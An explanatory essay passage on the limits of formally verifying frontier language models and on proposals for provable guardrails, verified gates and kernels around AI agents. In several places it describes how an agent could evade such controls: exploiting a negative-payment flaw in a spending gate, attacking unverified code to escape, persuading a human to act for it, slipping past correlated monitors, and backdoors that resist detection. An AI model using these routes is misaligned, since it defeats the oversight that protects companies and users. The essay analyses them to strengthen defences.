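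Urban and Miné also concluded from avionics practice that a method should be automatic and should remain sound when the computer rounds its results. Astrée meets both standards. The seL4 proof meets the second because the kernel uses whole numbers, but the proof took years of human work. Most network verifiers are automatic, but in 2021 the methods that always reach an answer were typically sound only for exact arithmetic. The 2026 competition still had to add a rule for counterexamples that depend on rounding.

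## What the comparison implies for frontier models

The developers of the strongest closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, so the best public figures come from companies that release their models' weights. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active at a time. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), a news report on the October launch, gives the same total but 49 billion active, also from Mistral's documentation.

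Kimi K3, announced by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, is a larger open model than Large 4, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot acknowledges on the Kimi blog that K3 still trails the best closed models, whose sizes are unknown.

Both are mixture-of-experts models, which hold many of their parameters in separate groups called experts. A component called a router picks a few experts for each token (16 of 896 in Kimi K3). The next table compares these models with VGG-16 and the larger of the competition's two small vision transformers. It also includes Large 4's predecessor, which has 675 billion parameters (Mistral, 2025).

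| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ VGG-16 | Total ÷ larger transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | 4,900 | 8.9 million |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 7,600 | 14 million |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | Not stated | 20,000 | 37 million |

Mistral's largest model grew by 56 per cent in ten months. According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, the largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters, so Kimi K3 raised the Chinese record by 75 per cent. By contrast, the largest network in the verification competition in 2026 was still VGG-16, which entered in 2022.

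### Why the ratios are not forecasts

The ratios of 7,600 and 14 million can't be turned into a reliable forecast of when verification will catch up with frontier models, because the answer depends on which networks set the trend. This is true even if frontier models stop growing at the size of Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters. The competition's largest network has not grown in four years, and on that trend verification would never catch up. Certified image classifiers grew from 51 million parameters in 2023, with LiResNet, to 2 billion in 2026, with LipNeXt, and at that pace they would reach 1.05 trillion in about five years. But a different certified classifier already had 1.1 billion parameters in 2023, and if growth is measured from that one, it would take 31 years.

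A certified classifier with a trillion parameters would still be an image classifier without attention, and its certificates would cover only nearly invisible changes to pictures. The two ratios are also based on proofs of different properties. Some of the VGG-16 proofs let only a few pixel values vary, while the transformer proofs let every value vary by one brightness step, and a chatbot needs neither kind of robustness.

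The gap is smaller when counting only active parameters, since Large 4 has about 380 times as many of these as VGG-16 has parameters in total. The active count is the right measure of the compute needed for one run, but a proof covers a range of inputs, and the router may pick different experts for different inputs in that range. There are about 7 × 10³³ ways to choose 16 experts from 896, and a verifier would have to rule out most of them or handle them separately. The total parameter count therefore matters when the range is wide.

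### Tight bounds and computing power

Lack of hardware is part of what stops verifiers from handling frontier models. Of the machines that Kaulen and colleagues list as available to teams in 2025, the largest had 256 GB of memory, and the graphics processors had at most 24 GB. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes 1,050 GB, so no tool could have loaded it on these machines. Buying more hardware solves this problem. Companies already spread such models over many processors, and computing the crudest bounds, which give every value a fixed range, takes only a few times as much arithmetic as an ordinary run.

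Tightness is much harder to improve with more computing power. If a verifier has to check both cases for every uncertain neuron, each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, and a computer 14 million times as fast would handle only about 24 more neurons in the same time. Real searches do better because settling one neuron often settles others. Better algorithms can also help more than faster hardware. On ACAS Xu, questions that took hours in 2017 took under two minutes in 2025, even for a tool that used no graphics processor.

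Attention is also hard to verify, since its bounds were already loose in networks with two or three layers. In mixture-of-experts models, the output can jump when a tiny change in the input makes the router swap one expert for another. A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so the method behind LipNeXt doesn't apply to it.

For some models, no feasible amount of computing may be enough for verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for giving AI systems mathematical guarantees, mentions research on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Someone can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier could prove most clean models of that kind free of backdoors. Because it would never give such a proof for a model with a backdoor, anyone could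 detect one by running the verifier and seeing whether it failed. That contradicts the assumption that detection is hard. So wherever such backdoors are possible, an efficient, sound verifier must also fail on nearly all clean models.

### The missing specification

A verifier also needs a property to prove, and no formal statement of "harmless" exists. The sentence "Mixing bleach with ammonia releases a toxic gas" protects most people who read it but could help a poisoner. A rule based only on the text must either block the warning for everyone or allow it for the poisoner too, because the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

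Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a mathematical description of a system's surroundings, which they call a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, but people often care about the relation between inputs and outcomes. Verifying that a system will "never cause a human to be harmed", for example, would require formal definitions of harm and causation. They cite theoretical proposals for each but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general.

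Some properties of a language model's output are easy to specify precisely, but they tend to be weak. For example, a bank could require that a model never print a particular password, but a model that prints it backwards, or one letter per reply, would satisfy that requirement. The specification of the C function `larger` had the same weakness without its third clause, but that clause was easy to find. To fix the password requirement, someone would have to list every way of conveying a secret.

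Another option is to let a second network define harm. Suppose a classifier scores each reply for harmfulness, and the property is that the score always stays below 0.5. This is precise too, and there is an easy way to make it true:

```
reply = model(prompt)
if score(reply) >= 0.5:  reply = "I can't help with that."
return reply
```

If the refusal message scores below 0.5, the program never returns a reply that scores 0.5 or more. The proof has two cases and holds for a model of any size, including one with 2.8 trillion parameters. But the whole difficulty is now in making the classifier accurate, since the program still returns a harmful reply that the classifier scores at 0.1.

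More computing power doesn't directly help with this obstacle. A more capable AI might draft better specifications, but people would still have to decide whether a draft captured what they wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and want societies to set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. These measures limit the damage from one bad specification but don't help if all the specifications omit the same thing.

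### Covering open-ended text

Even if someone found a good specification, the proof would still have to cover the inputs that a deployed model receives. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Kimi K3 and Large 4 both accept a million tokens, which allows 10⁵˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ prompts with the same vocabulary size.

Checking every variant of a prompt individually is feasible only when the set of variants is very small. A prompt of 100 tokens has about 10 million variants that differ in one token, and a company with enough hardware could run them all. About 50 trillion differ in two tokens. A paraphrase may change every token, and someone would have to define which paraphrases count. This problem already arose with the competition's sentence classifiers.

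CompCert's theorem covers infinitely many programs because C has a limited list of constructs, which the proof can handle case by case. English has no comparable list, since a sentence can quote another sentence, give instructions in code or refer back to something 50,000 tokens earlier. More computing power will therefore only slightly increase the range of inputs a proof can cover, unless somebody finds a structure in language models that makes an argument by cases possible.

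An agent is even harder to verify, because its actions change what it reads next. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so a proof that covers only the kinds of input seen in the past would gradually stop applying.

### The case for proofs about the surrounding system

The best-known advocates of mathematical guarantees for advanced AI mostly propose to prove properties of something other than the network itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that an advanced AI can do harm only through its actions in the world, so people can protect themselves with provable guardrails around those actions.

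Bayesian Investor's blog post *Provably Safe AI* (2023), which found the plan plausible, breaks it into steps. Developers build trustworthy AIs that can find and check proofs, and they write down the safety properties that every AI should obey. They keep training powerful networks as before. They then use mechanistic interpretability to translate what a network has learned into more traditional software, and the proof-finding AIs prove that the software has those properties. Because the proof is about the extracted program, it doesn't have to cover the network's trillion parameters.

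In a passage quoted by Stephen Downes, Tegmark and Omohundro recommend tackling "unsolved yet easier and very well-specified challenges" before trying to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". Their examples include cybersecurity, privacy and critical infrastructure. Proofs in these areas would resemble seL4's more than anything in the network competition.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark (2025) proposes a simpler plan, in which companies use their most powerful networks to write programs together with proofs, and deploy only the programs. In this process, which he calls vericoding, a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the code and the proof, and a small checker, which he says takes 300 lines of Python, confirms the proof. He compares the network to a scientist who invents a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask the scientist for the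 algorithm as code and verify it, rather than put the scientist in the rocket to steer.

Tegmark gave success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean for AI that wrote code and proved it correct. When people supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Failed attempts waste time but do not compromise safety, because the checker rejects bad proofs. Tegmark expected the rates to improve quickly, and agents have since proved every theorem in at least one benchmark of Rust programs.

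He also conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code, much as people can write down a modest part of what they know and cats can't write down any. If he is right, stronger networks would be easier to replace with programs. He offers no measurements, and the rocket is a favourable example because engineers can state what a good trajectory is. There may be no program much shorter than the network that captures a doctor's impression that a patient looks unwell, and nobody has a specification to verify it against.

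Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, go further and want a quantitative guarantee for the AI together with the hardware and software around it. A verifier would establish that the whole system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The team also includes Sanjit Seshia, who explained in 2016 why learning makes specifications and environments hard to write down, and Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex.

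The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computation continues, rather than a proof that harm is impossible. Regulators could then set a tolerated frequency for accidents of each size.

Their main argument is that testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. It is also hard to rule out by testing that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test. Even without that problem, showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The evidence for this is weak, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37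 per cent chance of the same record. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million miles without a failure.

### Objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the real world is too messy for such proofs. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he thinks it would be very difficult to measure starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees, because measurement errors can grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring ten times as accurately extends a prediction by only 3.3 days. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed these limits, which he says engineers have understood for decades.

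Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer, because they allow a world model that exaggerates what could go wrong. For example, proving that a factory robot never injures anyone seems to require a model of human bodies. But if the robot is in a locked cage with nobody inside, it can't hit anyone as long as its arm stays in the cage, and proving that requires only a model of the arm's geometry and its motors' strength.

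This depends on finding a cage, which for a chatbot would be a set of replies that are safe whoever reads them. Such a set would exclude most of what makes the chatbot useful. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose systems, which worry Dalrymple and colleagues most, than for a narrow controller.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that proposals relying on proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and they recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. A narrower guarantee is within reach, since a verified DNA-synthesis machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. That proof would only require reasoning about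 string comparison, but it wouldn't protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he denies that this can replace safety work on the models, partly because he thinks verified software would be uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI. Tegmark doesn't dispute that companies are racing, but he thinks they should stop, and that controllable tools could deliver cures for cancer and much else if people took the time to build them. They disagree about whether companies and governments would accept weaker products for the sake of control, and no advance in verification would settle that.

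The low uptake of formal methods is weaker evidence against them than it was in 2024. Verification was rare partly because proofs took years of expert work, and AI agents have since sharply reduced that work for a kernel and a compiler. But making proofs easier to produce does not correct an inaccurate model of the world.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has proposed relaxing the requirement for proof. His group looks for heuristic explanations, which are formal arguments that estimate how a network behaves but may later turn out to be wrong.

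Suppose a simplified description of a network makes 1,000 small errors, each either +1 or −1. A proof must allow for all of them having the same sign, so it can only bound the total error at 1,000. A heuristic argument rests on the assumption that the errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, in which case the positive and negative errors mostly cancel and the total lies between −100 and 100 more than 99.8 per cent of the time. The compact proofs for small transformers could not use this kind of cancellation.

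Hilton judges an explanation by how much surprise it leaves. If a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, random guessing would match it once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, which is 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes 200 bits to state and leaves 50 bits unexplained has a total of 250 bits, so it accounts for the result better than one with a total of 700.

The method gives no worst-case guarantee, and an attacker searches for the inputs on which the errors add up rather than cancel. It would also still need a formal description of the behaviour to avoid. But its less rigorous arguments might remain informative in networks where every sound bound is too loose to use. Whether they can do so at the scale of a frontier model is an open research question.

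### Verified software around an unverified model

A proof the size of seL4's can already do something useful here, because it doesn't depend on the model at all. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. It has no direct access to the bank and must send each request to a small gate program, which resets its total every morning:

```
if amount <= 100 and spent + amount <= 1000:
    spent = spent + amount
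    pay(account, amount)
```

`spent` must never exceed 1,000. It starts at 0 and changes only when the new total is at most 1,000, so the requirement holds whatever the agent requests.

The theorem is true, but the gate has a flaw. If the agent asks to pay −500, both tests pass and `spent` falls by 500. If the bank ignores negative payments, the agent can then pay out 500 more than the daily limit without violating the requirement. Adding the test `amount > 0` fixes this, but the agent could still send 1,000 a day to a fraudster. A list of approved accounts would prevent that, though the agent couldn't pay a new supplier until a person added it.

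The gate is useless if the agent can bypass it, and a verified kernel can help prevent this. On seL4, a program can use only the objects for which it holds capabilities. If only the gate holds the capability for the bank connection, programs that the agent writes and runs can reach the bank only through the gate. The seL4 Foundation says that seL4 can run underneath another operating system and be added to existing systems step by step, so a company would not have to rewrite all of the agent's tools.

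A trillion-parameter model could not itself run on a verified configuration of seL4, because it needs many processors and no verified configuration covers more than one core or the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. The guarantee would therefore apply only to the programs that carry out the model's requests, and the machines that hold its weights would need other protections. A capable agent trying to escape would do best to attack the unverified parts, such as the cache-handling code in which seL4's developers fixed a critical flaw in 2026. People also decide which program receives which capability, so one mistaken grant gives the agent authority it should not have, even though the proofs still hold.

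An agent can also persuade a person to act for it, such as an accountant who makes the payment, even if the kernel and the gate both work correctly. Companies can add monitors that watch for such attempts, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe how to combine imperfect safeguards. If two monitors each miss 1 attempt in 100, and their failures are independent, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. Independence is a strong assumption for two networks trained on similar data. If the second monitor also misses half of the attempts that the first one misses, 1 in 200 gets past both.

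If an AI writes a program and proves that it meets a specification, the model isn't part of the running system, so nobody has to predict what the model will do. But the proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification requires only that the output be a sorted copy of the input, a program that also sends the list to a stranger can meet it. A sandbox that denies the program network access prevents this.

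The combination works for sorting, payments and perhaps rocket steering, where people can specify the correct result in advance. It helps much less when the product is the model's own judgement, as in medical advice, because the reply must leave the sandbox to be useful and might itself do harm.
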